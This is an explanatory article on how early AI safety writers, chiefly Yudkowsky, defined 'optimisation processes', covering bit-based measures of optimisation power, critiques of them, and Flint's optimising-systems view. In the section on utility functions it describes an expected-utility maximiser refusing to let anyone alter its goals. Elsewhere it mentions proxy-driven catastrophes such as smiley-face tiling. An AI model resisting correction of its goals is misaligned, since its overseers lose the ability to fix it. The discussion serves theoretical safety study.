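# Optimisation processes in early AI safety writing: how they were defined and whether humans count

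## Why early writers replaced "intelligence" with "optimisation process"

Early writers on AI safety used "optimisation process" to mean anything that reliably steers the future into a small set of outcomes that rank high by some standard. The standard need not be a conscious aim. Natural selection counts because it keeps producing organisms that are good at reproducing. An engineer designing a car also counts, as would a future AI that rearranged the world to suit a formula in its code.

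The phrase "optimisation process" comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He was using it by early 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, and later in essays on the blog Overcoming Bias. He had come to think that the words "intelligence", "mind" and "goal" led people to reason badly about machines, because each brings a person to mind.

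### From two cases to three

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contrasts evolution with human thought. Evolution has no foresight, so a new part spreads through a population only if it is immediately useful alongside the genes that are already common there. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary eye that needs five genes. If each gene is present in 20% of animals, independently of the rest, only one animal in 3,125 has a whole eye, and a gene that depends on the other four is rarely useful. A human designer can plan all five parts together. Yudkowsky called evolution "an unintelligent process" and described the humans who would build AI as intelligent ones.

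Six years later, Yudkowsky still thought the contrast between evolution and intelligence was real, but he had decided it was too narrow. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares his younger self to someone who divides all fruit into apples and strawberries. Emil Gilliam, a reader of the 2002 draft, had pointed out that the AI it described looked a good deal like a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably beyond human engineers, since they would not understand it while building it. By 2008 he regarded this answer as an excuse. He had two examples of things that produce intricate working machinery, evolution and human intelligence, and since an AI was plainly not evolution, he had modelled it on human intelligence.

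The third example came from a science-fiction story that he never finished. Its plot depended on a physical effect that did not think and had not evolved, but that reached backwards through time and limited what could happen. If event C had to occur, then so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B.

Yudkowsky's published essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a similar device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Its user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. An outcome with ordinary probability *P* and reset probability *r* then ends up with a probability proportional to *P* × (1 − *r*). For example, if a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset on heads and 1% on tails, the user sees tails at odds of 99 to 1. If a machine dispenses money, and the reset probability is 99.999999% for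 $10 but 99.99999% for $100, then $100 becomes ten times likelier relative to $10 than it was before, although nothing inside the pump has worked out how to get money.

In the essay's example, a man in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building, so he sets the pump's reset probability to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. It would be wrong to say that the pump disobeyed or misunderstood him, because it has no mind.

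Yudkowsky wrote that considering human intelligence, natural selection and the plot device side by side forced him to generalise. In his account, each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

This is a recollection, and he warned in the same essay that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. The mailing list suggests a more gradual change. In a September message titled *Rationality, intelligence, evolution*, Yudkowsky (2002) was already looking for a term that covered both evolution and people. He proposed "nonaccidental achievement", meaning development towards an end state that recurs across very different physical systems. Successful reproduction qualifies because it is the apparent end of widely different organisms and accounts for much of their complexity. The dynamics of stars have nothing comparable. Intelligence was the special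 case in which a system gets results using an internal model of the world.

So Yudkowsky was not working with a simple two-way division in 2002. But in the same message he explained evolution as an imperfect approximation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, so he was still using a standard of good reasoning as the template for everything else. The story may have added the case of a device with no beliefs to revise, which does not fit that template. The new phrase was in use by 4 January 2004, when Perry Metzger's *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence* (2004) quoted Yudkowsky as calling intelligence "a vastly faster optimization process".

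### What the change of word removes

Four months later, Yudkowsky (2004) used the phrase in a formal proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and should act where those wishes agree. The paper opens with a "misleading terminology alert", in which Yudkowsky explains that he will keep writing "Artificial Intelligence" although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. "Friendly" was his technical term for an AI whose effects are good for people.

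Yudkowsky wanted people to stop picturing an AI as an attentive student. Many people proposed to make AI safe by giving it a few moral principles, and he called this anthropomorphism. They were imagining how the principles would affect a human listener, who already shares most human feelings and uses them to fill in the gaps. He suggested that an AI trained to make humans smile might instead cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He was just as keen to discourage religious awe. He wrote that a Really Powerful Optimization Process "is not a god", and he felt no obligation to change his opinions to match its output.

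He gave a fuller explanation in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, draft of 2006). People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because human brains are alike. They do the same with non-human things, often without noticing. Yudkowsky cited a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about God, or about a computer called Uncomp whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. People who firmly professed that God could be in many places at once retold the stories as if God were in one place, doing one thing after another. The Uncomp group made the same kind of mistake, though significantly less often.

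People also keep this habit after someone corrects them. Pulp magazine covers used to show insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. If someone objected that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might reply that the alien, once it had met humans, would realise that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. Yudkowsky answered that the alien might be able to do this, but that if it likes hard shells, it has no reason to want to.

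People expect a superintelligence to be clever enough to see that its goal is foolish, or isn't what its programmers meant, and to reconsider it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traced this expectation to the word "goal". Many of the 71 definitions of intelligence collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg mention achieving goals or solving problems. People imagine that a goal belongs to someone who wants something and can change their mind. This expectation makes no sense when applied to the Outcome Pump, which will not reconsider whether to increase distance from the building's centre.

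The pump shows that a process can reach very improbable outcomes without being able to reconsider its target. This does not mean that an AI must lack that ability, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is itself a design for a system that revises its own target. The new vocabulary removes the default assumption that any capable mind will drift towards sensible aims. Whether a particular system does so then depends on how it works.

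Yudkowsky (2008) also had a more practical reason. He argued in *Optimization* that a discussion of AI's global effects needs only the notion of a powerful optimisation process. If a machine's outputs wipe out humanity, people are dead even if someone insists that the machine is "not really intelligent". A machine that can barely steer events will do little good or harm, whatever anyone calls it. He kept the word "intelligence" for optimisation that uses few resources. When a commenter remarked that a car-maker depends on the society around him, Yudkowsky agreed and said this was partly why he avoided the word "optimizer". Producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and natural selection is not a single thing either.

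The computer scientist Bill Hibbard did not find the phrase helpful. He took it to mean that a non-sentient device would stand in for a superintelligence. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that such a device would still need values to guide its learning while it developed, as brains and evolution do. He also thought that a system which mistook smiley faces for happy people would not be intelligent enough to count as superintelligent. This second objection fails, because a system could recognise happy people perfectly well and still be set to produce something else. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in a note added to the Outcome Pump essay in 2024, after readers took the essay to be about what an AI could understand. The first objection is stronger, because "optimisation process" describes what a thing does to the future and not how anyone could build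 it.

The claims made using the phrase became more modest over time. An early version of Davis's wiki entry *Really Powerful Optimization Process* said that an AI without human traits or sentience "isn't a successor-species to humanity" and is just a powerful device. The later version says only that such an AI could, in theory, still be a really powerful optimization process. By 2012 the phrase had become a routine tool of analysis. *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) recommends it as a way to "taboo" intelligence, which means explaining what one means without using the word.

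### The working vocabulary

To claim that a process narrows the future, one has to specify which futures were possible. The state space is the set of all outcomes, or all designs, that could have occurred. For two coin tosses, it has four members. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, whose state space contains every possible arrangement of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of these arrangements is a vehicle of any kind, and even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse.

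"Worse" presupposes a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A son whose mother is in a burning building might rank her coming out unhurt above her coming out badly burned, and both above her dying. A ranking may also be implicit in what a process does, without anyone holding it. Given a state space and an ordering, one can ask how often chance would do as well as the process did, and Yudkowsky expressed the answer as a measure in bits.

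An ordering of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose a ladder gives the woman an even chance of escaping unhurt or falling to her death, while the stairs would certainly leave her burned but alive. To choose, the son needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. With 10 for unhurt, 6 for burned and 0 for dead, the ladder is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and the stairs are worth 6, so he takes the stairs. If burned is worth only 3, the ordering is unchanged, but he takes the ladder because 5 is more than 3.

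An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. If it can modify itself and its utility function is fixed, it will not let anyone tamper with that function, because a future in which it pursues something else will usually score badly by the function it has now. This worried Yudkowsky from early on. But expected-utility maximisers are only one kind of optimisation process. The Outcome Pump does not choose actions, and Yudkowsky remarked in 2004 that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions".

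Natural selection needs variation among organisms, inheritance of the traits that vary, and differential reproduction, meaning that organisms with some of those traits tend to leave more offspring. If 1% of the moths in a wood are dark, young moths inherit their parents' colour, and dark moths leave 10% more offspring than pale ones, a little over half the moths will be dark after fifty generations. Without inheritance, the advantage would not build up. Biologists would call the dark moths fitter, because fitness is the expected number of copies that an organism or gene leaves in later generations. In the 2004 exchange, Yudkowsky had listed substantial differences in fitness among the conditions for noticeable selection, and Metzger replied that slight differences are enough, because they grow like compound interest.

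In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky combined these ideas in a map. A tiny circle contains all human minds, and a slightly larger one contains all biological life. Both are in a corner of the huge space of possible minds, which is itself part of the still larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection is in that largest space but outside the space of minds, because it is an optimisation process but not a mind.

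Later writers have disputed most of these boundaries. Some still defined optimisation as hitting a small target. Others defined it by a whole system's tendency to reach the same state from many starting points, by a search inside the system, or by whether describing the system as having goals gives the best predictions. These definitions cover different things, and it is not obvious whether a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl should count. Writers also disagree about the two founding examples, because it is unclear whether natural selection ranks anything and whether people are consistent enough to qualify. Even if selection, people and AI all belong in the same category, it remains to be shown that we can learn anything about AI from the other two.

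## The view that optimising means hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's definition is the oldest of these. In *Optimization* and the discussion beneath it, he described an optimisation process as something that, from a range of starting conditions, gets the future into a small region of the state space that ranks high in its preference ordering. He saw no point in describing a chain of events as having a goal if the slightest disturbance would send it somewhere else.

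The region need not contain the best outcome. A tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the Corolla's atoms would make a faster or safer car, so the Corolla isn't optimal. Yudkowsky still called it optimised, because its designers had to find one of the rare arrangements that make a car.

### Counting the bits

To measure how small the target was, one needs a preference ordering and a way to compare the sizes of sets of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting will do:

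1. Count the states that rank at least as high as the outcome that actually happened, including that outcome.
2. Divide by the number of states in the whole space. This gives the chance that a random pick would do at least as well.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm, which turns the fraction into bits.

Suppose an engineer chooses from 1,048,576 (2²⁰) designs. If she finds the best one, only one design in 2²⁰ is as good, so she scores 20 bits. If she finds the 1,024th best, 1,024 designs are at least as good, which is 1 in 1,024, so she scores 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the target. Scores for independent problems add up, so if she finds the best of 1,048,576 engines and the best of 1,048,576 gearboxes, she scores 40 bits.

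On a continuous scale, the count becomes a share of the total length or volume. Hitting the single best point exactly then scores infinitely many bits, as the researcher Alex Altair accepted in the discussion of his *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023).

Counting treats every state as equally likely. A month after *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gave a more general version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which replaces the count with a baseline, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if nothing were optimising. If *p*(*y*) is the baseline probability of outcome *y*, the score for reaching outcome *x* is

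−log₂ Σ *p*(*y*), summed over every *y* ranked at least as high as *x*.

Suppose the engineer's parts fit together in only a few ways, so a random assembly has a one-in-four chance of being at least as good as the 1,024th-best design. The same design would then count as 2 bits of optimisation instead of 10.

The score also depends on how finely the preference ordering divides the outcomes. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a power station around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. The score ignores every change that the process is indifferent to, so it doesn't measure impact.

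Yudkowsky thought optimisation was physically possible because people care about some details of the universe more than others. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and by the second law of thermodynamics that bit has to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. If people cared equally about every detail, there would be nowhere to put the entropy.

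He also treated a high score as strong evidence that an optimiser is at work. A commenter objected that this repeats a well-known mistake with p-values in statistics. If every optimiser that might be present would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because to use the score as evidence, one also needs to know how well an optimiser would probably have done.

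The hardest step is choosing the baseline. Yudkowsky described a friend driving him to an airport through streets he doesn't know. He can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To score the friend, one imagines the car turning at random at every junction and asks how often it would get there as quickly. *Meaning and Agency* (2023), an essay on this example, calls the random driver rather artificial. Yudkowsky believes his friend is competent, so to construct the baseline he has to remove that belief and keep all his others. This requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent.

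Garrett Baker raised a related worry in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by mattmacdermott (2023). If the score reflects surprise, then someone who understood a machine completely would have to conclude that it doesn't optimise. The reply gave the example of a room-tidying robot whose owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it, so a tidy room scores 11 bits. The score is still 11 if she is certain that the robot will work, because the probability concerns what would have happened without it. She could check what happens without the robot by preparing the same messy room twice and leaving the robot out once. This answers Baker, but it relies on the robot being easy to remove, and nobody can remove natural selection from the biosphere.

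### Power and intelligence

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a high number of bits was not enough to make a process intelligent. It also had to use few resources and cope with many kinds of problem. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch both and learn to do either. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a powerful optimiser, but only of chess positions.

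A commenter called Nominull objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, losing his limbs makes a man less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it makes him less powerful, and that if he can still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent. Another commenter described a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can achieve things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him cleverer.

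The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and political power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Patel (2026) raises the same issue in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objecting that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yudkowsky's definition addresses this objection because efficiency is supposed to discount resources, and Stalin had those of a state.

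It is less clear how to do the discounting. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, and Hanson replied that this made little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky agreed that it was "not a very good measure". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetical operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. He was more confident about comparisons with equal resources. He thought human engineers would far outdo biology if they had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. He accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ranking, with no single figure for intelligence.

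*Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* instead builds the baseline from the agent's own options. It compares the actual future with the futures that would result from every combination of signals a brain could send down the spinal cord in a given time. Paralysis then doesn't make a person count as less intelligent, because none of the alternative signals would have raised an arm either.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly distinguishes a model's score at a high level of spending from the spending it needs to reach a fixed score. The score at high spending resembles optimisation power. The spending needed for a fixed score measures efficiency, and it has no finite value for a model that can't reach that score.

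Yudkowsky's vocabulary, without his arithmetic, reached an academic publisher in 2012 in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm in a Springer volume. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) argued that the word "intelligence" misleads because people like intelligence and so expect other good qualities to come with it. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines might be more moral than humans, partly because criminality correlates with low IQ in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm answered that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the brains and societies that might explain the correlation. To avoid the word "intelligence", they wrote "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence". If such a machine aims to maximise paperclips, its optimisation power gives no reason to expect it to be honest or to decide that it has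 made enough.

However, they used "optimization power" to mean optimal goal fulfilment in a wide variety of environments. This definition has no state space, target or bits, and it already includes the breadth that Yudkowsky reserved for intelligence. Muehlhauser's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) then defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, a ratio that Yudkowsky had already conceded was a poor measure. So the definition that academic readers saw was much closer to that of Shane Legg, one of the original measure's sharpest critics, than to Yudkowsky's.

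### Small targets that are easy to hit

Legg had recently developed a rival measure with Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted their common features and expressed them mathematically. They summarised intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In the comments on *Optimization*, Legg argued that the size of a target isn't enough to determine how hard it is to hit. If the whole space slopes smoothly towards the best point, a very simple method will find a tiny target in a gigantic space. If the slopes are misleading or absent, a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find.

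Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of finding the shortest possible vector, where a vector is a list of numbers and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The answer is always a list of zeros. If each number has ten bits of precision, it can take 1,024 values, so finding the answer for a list of one number scores 10 bits. With 1,000 numbers there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors, only one of which has length zero, so the answer scores 10,000 bits. A program can produce it by writing "0" a thousand times. A chess player who found the single best of 35 legal moves forty times in a row would score about 205 bits.

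The score can also grow when the task stays the same. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered a search for the shortest program that outputs the human genome. Raising the size limit on the programs searched from one gigabyte to ten hardly changes the task, but it adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program.

A commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each involve producing a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only solutions are all zeros and all ones, and success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, even though writing the song is harder.

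Yudkowsky replied that his critics were confusing how difficult a problem feels, how much optimisation power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. Kasparov had to exert himself in every game, while Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button. Deep Blue was still working after they pressed it. Similarly, people find it effortless to keep their hearts beating, but part of the brainstem works on it continuously. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, and the programmers with something like natural selection, which also builds optimisers.

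He also denied that a problem has a difficulty of its own. Natural selection moves along a smooth slope in small steps, while a human can calculate the slope and its curvature and jump ahead. He recognised only random selection as a neutral standard. Toby's uniform string seems easy because Toby immediately thinks of a short program that prints it. A mind that could only try strings at random, with a tester that answered "good" or "bad", would take longer to find the uniform string than to find a song. To measure how impressive a solution is, he suggested asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the problem.

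Another commenter noticed that the example depends on the tester. If the tester reports how many digits differ from the majority, a program can flip one digit at a time, keep the changes that help, and finish in about ten million tries without any insight into the problem. There is no equally simple measure of how nice a song sounds. So some of the difference in difficulty comes from the structure of the problem and the available feedback, as Legg had said, and not just from what humans find obvious.

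Yudkowsky's reply successfully defends the score as a description of results, since the zero vector is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors however easily a program reaches it. But he had proposed the score as a way "to quantify the power of a mind or mindlike process", and Legg pointed out that a very simple algorithm with a huge score is not a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

Dividing bits by the resources used doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the trivial program that writes zeros look even better. That program gets about ten bits for each number it writes, while Deep Blue examined hundreds of millions of positions a second to choose among a few dozen moves. The program is unintelligent only because it can't do anything else. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this kind of breadth, which was central to Legg and Hutter's earlier formula.

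### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Roko, another commenter on *Optimization*, thought the definition was good but left out the case he cared about most. A car-maker has the concepts to describe the car he wants, but people who set off a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by superhuman intelligence) have no concepts for the important features of the world that would follow. Roko wanted a separate term, "vari-optimization", for a process that changes its own list of possible states as it goes.

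Roko compared this to growing up. A three-year-old can't express most of what adults value for its own sake, such as mathematical elegance or fine literature. Roko hoped to experience things he couldn't yet imagine, and argued that nobody can state this hope as an optimisation problem, because optimisation always takes place over a known set of states.

Yudkowsky answered that a mind with new concepts usually finds new routes to its old goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes are steering towards the same result as ancient candle-makers, using parts of reality the candle-makers knew nothing about. He acknowledged that a mind might have to restate its ultimate values when its picture of the world changed, but his reply set that problem aside.

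The geothermal example shows that the definition can handle a process that discovers new means, but Roko was talking about new ends, which the reply doesn't address. An observer with a complete list of states could still score the three-year-old's later life, but would have to choose between the child's ranking and the adult's, and the measure doesn't specify which to use. The definition therefore works best for processes whose preferences stay fixed while they act. Yudkowsky said in the same thread that most things worth calling optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone watches them.

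### Putting utilities into the measure

The original measure uses only the order of the outcomes. If someone gets the second-best outcome of three, the score is the same whether it was nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott looked for a measure that would account for these differences. Its inputs are a utility function and two probability distributions, a default one for what happens without the action and another for what happens with it.

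The difficulty is that utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the score. The researcher John Wentworth had shown how to convert any utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility means matching that distribution as closely as possible, and the closeness of the match can be measured in bits. But each extra bit then corresponds to one extra unit of utility, so multiplying the utilities by 5 also multiplies the bits by 5.

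Another idea was to measure all utilities from the worst outcome, and to ask what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 2, 4 and 10, someone who gets the 4 scores −log₂(14/16), or about 0.19 bits. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening raises the score to almost the 1 bit that Yudkowsky's formula gives. (The post describes such an addition as pushing the score down towards zero, but with this formula the score rises.) An impossible outcome shouldn't change the score in either direction.

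In a sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) set out seven requirements for a measure of optimisation. Their table compares Yudkowsky's measure with a new one that the researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested to them.

| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | No | Yes |
| Multiplying all utilities by a positive number has no effect | Yes | Yes |
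| Adding a number to all utilities has no effect | Yes | Yes |
| The score is zero if expected utility stays at its default level | No | Yes |
| Higher expected utility always means a higher score | No | Yes |
| The score for a random mix of two actions is the weighted average of their scores | Yes | No |
| The measure is "interesting and not weird" | Debatable | Apparently |

An example with three outcomes shows how Yudkowsky's measure fails. The outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one third. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best or the worst outcome has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. Doing nothing also scores higher than the safe action, at 0.72 bits on average, even though the safe action improves expected utility.

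This is a serious fault in a measure of how well an agent chooses between gambles. Yudkowsky had anticipated part of it. He wrote that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function, and that one should then ask how many of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as that plan's.

*Optimisation Measures* then proves a result about the first six requirements. The rule about mixtures makes the score an average over outcomes, and the rule about higher expected utility makes that average rank all gambles exactly as expected utility does. By a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the number attached to each outcome must be its utility, with some choice of zero and unit. So any measure that satisfies all six is just expected utility, rescaled so that the default scores zero. Nobody would learn anything new about optimisation from such a measure.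 But the seventh requirement is informal, and a clever choice of unit might still be interesting, so the two writers called the result only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure can satisfy all seven.

Garrabrant's proposal drops the rule about mixtures. It starts with how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes from their defaults. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is the smallest shift that would have achieved at least the same expected utility, so an agent gets no credit for shifting the probabilities more than necessary. If two outcomes are equally likely by default and an action raises the probability of the better one to 90%, the score is about 0.74 bits. If expected utility falls, a similar calculation gives a negative score.

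The proposal has an odd consequence in simple cases. If the action makes the better outcome certain, the divergence is infinite, and so is the score. Someone who always turns a coin heads up would have infinite optimisation power, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives one bit.

Altair concluded instead that utilities don't belong in the measure at all. An agent needs them to choose between gambles, but he sees optimisation as only movement up an ordering. This is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's formula as a description of what has happened, but it means giving up on using the formula to compare risky actions, and it doesn't address Legg's objection.

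Later formal work has mostly addressed different questions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a measure of goal-directedness, which they can calculate for a known utility function or for a class of them, and prove that it meets several requirements they set. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimisation power as a number *k* that the theorist supplies, along with a target and an initial distribution over states of the world, rather than as something to be inferred from results. At *k* = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As *k* increases, the expected value of the target never falls, and as *k* goes to infinity it approaches the highest possible value.

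*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats optimisation pressure as adjustable, with a baseline that gives equal probability to every policy, or rule for choosing actions, in a particular set. Low pressure keeps the agent close to that baseline. The paper proves that a capable enough agent, maximising an imperfect stand-in for what people want, will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in is astronomically detailed. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a suitable stand-in can still lead to better results than people get today. Theorems like these only have to describe what happens as the pressure on a given agent rises, so they don't require a common scale for comparing a chess computer with a program that writes zeros.

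## The view that optimising means a whole system settling into a target state

Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, which is hard to choose for a process that nobody can remove. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that avoids this problem. He considered the whole system, including whatever might be doing the optimising, and asked how it behaves when disturbed.

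Flint defines an "optimising system" as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of configurations from anywhere within a larger set, even if something knocks it off course. The small set is the target set, and the larger one is the basin of attraction. Both ideas come from dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time under a fixed rule. Mathematicians in that field call the target set an attractor.

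### A square root and a house

Flint's first example is a computer that calculates the square root of 2. It uses gradient descent to find the number *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step, it works out the slope at its current estimate, which is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves a little way downhill. Suppose it starts at 1 and moves by 0.05 times the slope. The slope at 1 is −4, so the estimate rises by 0.2 to 1.2. The next estimates are 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and they approach 1.414.

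Now suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 0.5 while the program is running. The next estimates are 0.675, 0.883, 1.099, 1.273 and 1.370, and the program still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable mid-calculation.

The basin doesn't include every number, although Flint wrote that the first guess can be any number. A negative guess leads to −1.414, and a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. With a step of 0.05, every guess between 0 and about 2.65 leads to 1.414. From 3, the program overshoots to −1.2 and settles at −1.414. From 4, it jumps to −7.2 and then to about 65, and the numbers keep growing. The smaller step in Flint's own code, 0.001, raises the upper limit of that range to about 15.9.

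He applies the same description to people building a house. He imagines the builders sealed in a chamber with materials, a blueprint, food, beds, a power source and a reason to do the work. The contents of the chamber will tend towards an arrangement that includes a house matching the blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night and moves the timber, the builders will find the timber and put up a new wall. The basin contains all the arrangements with usable materials and builders who can still work. If someone scrambles the atoms until no living builders remain, no house will appear.

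### What the definition requires

The target set has to be smaller than the basin, which excludes anything that merely stays as it is, such as water in a capped bottle. But the target set can contain many states. For example, a tree that loses a branch will grow into a different shape, and Flint includes every full-grown shape in the target.

The clause about disturbances adds less than it seems to. As a reviewer of Flint's essay pointed out, a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway, by the definition of a basin. But the clause does describe a useful test, since pushing the system and watching whether it recovers shows how far the basin extends.

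Flint also insists on studying a closed system. In the square-root example, the system is the physical computer rather than the line of possible numbers, which is inert and acted on from outside. He doesn't assume that the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that gets optimised, and he thinks a tree has no such division. He compares asking which part of the tree is the optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it doesn't make this particular tree grow. The tree's DNA is not a separate optimiser either, because every cell has a copy, and the copies can do nothing without the cells, roots and leaves.

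People who hold this view can still talk about AI programs. One commenter suggested calling a program a goal-directed AI if adding it to some environment turns that environment into an optimising system with an interesting target.

The second difference Flint saw was that Yudkowsky considered how improbable the final state was, not whether the system would recover from a disturbance. This difference is smaller than it seems, because Yudkowsky had also said that an optimisation process should reach its target from a range of starting conditions. The larger difference is that Flint's definition uses neither the preference ordering nor the baseline.

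He compares optimising systems by three properties:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley unless there is a barrier in the way. If a capable robot is there to lift the ball over barriers, the system is more robust.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, and a tree doesn't.
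- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny physical change would give the system a different target. Changing the 2 in the square-root program to a 3 sends it to 1.732. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

Flint observed that systems with high duality are often fragile in one place. The robot can still work if someone moves the vase, but changing a single bit of its memory may disable it. A commenter replied that a well-built AI would survive losing a server and would still be the part doing the optimising. Flint agreed that fragility is not a reliable way to identify the optimiser.

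### Purpose as feedback

The idea is much older than Flint's essay. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose for both animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if negative feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal correct the movement while it is under way. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, but a snake striking at a frog may not, because it gets no further information about the frog's position once the strike has begun.

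Gerd Sommerhoff gave a more general criterion in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He counted an organism's response as directed at a result if, in different circumstances, the response would have changed in just the way needed to bring about the same result.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel built on this in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He described a goal-directed system as one in which a change in one part that would take the system away from its goal sets off compensating changes elsewhere. For example, when a person gets cold, the blood vessels in the skin narrow and the muscles shiver, so body temperature stays about the same. Such a system reaches the same end from different starting points and after disturbances, which is very close to Flint's definition.

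But Nagel also required that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently. For example, a cold wind could blow on an animal that failed to shiver. A ball in a bowl doesn't meet this requirement, because the force pulling it back depends entirely on how far it has moved. Flint has no such requirement, so he counts the ball as an optimising system and treats its difference from an animal as a matter of degree.

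Flint also treats an object and its surroundings as one system, whereas the 1943 paper classified the behaviour of an object, such as a torpedo, in relation to its surroundings. His three properties then provide a way to compare a ball, a tree and a robot. Retargetability is especially relevant to computers, because someone can often change a computer's target by editing a few characters.

### Answers found in one step

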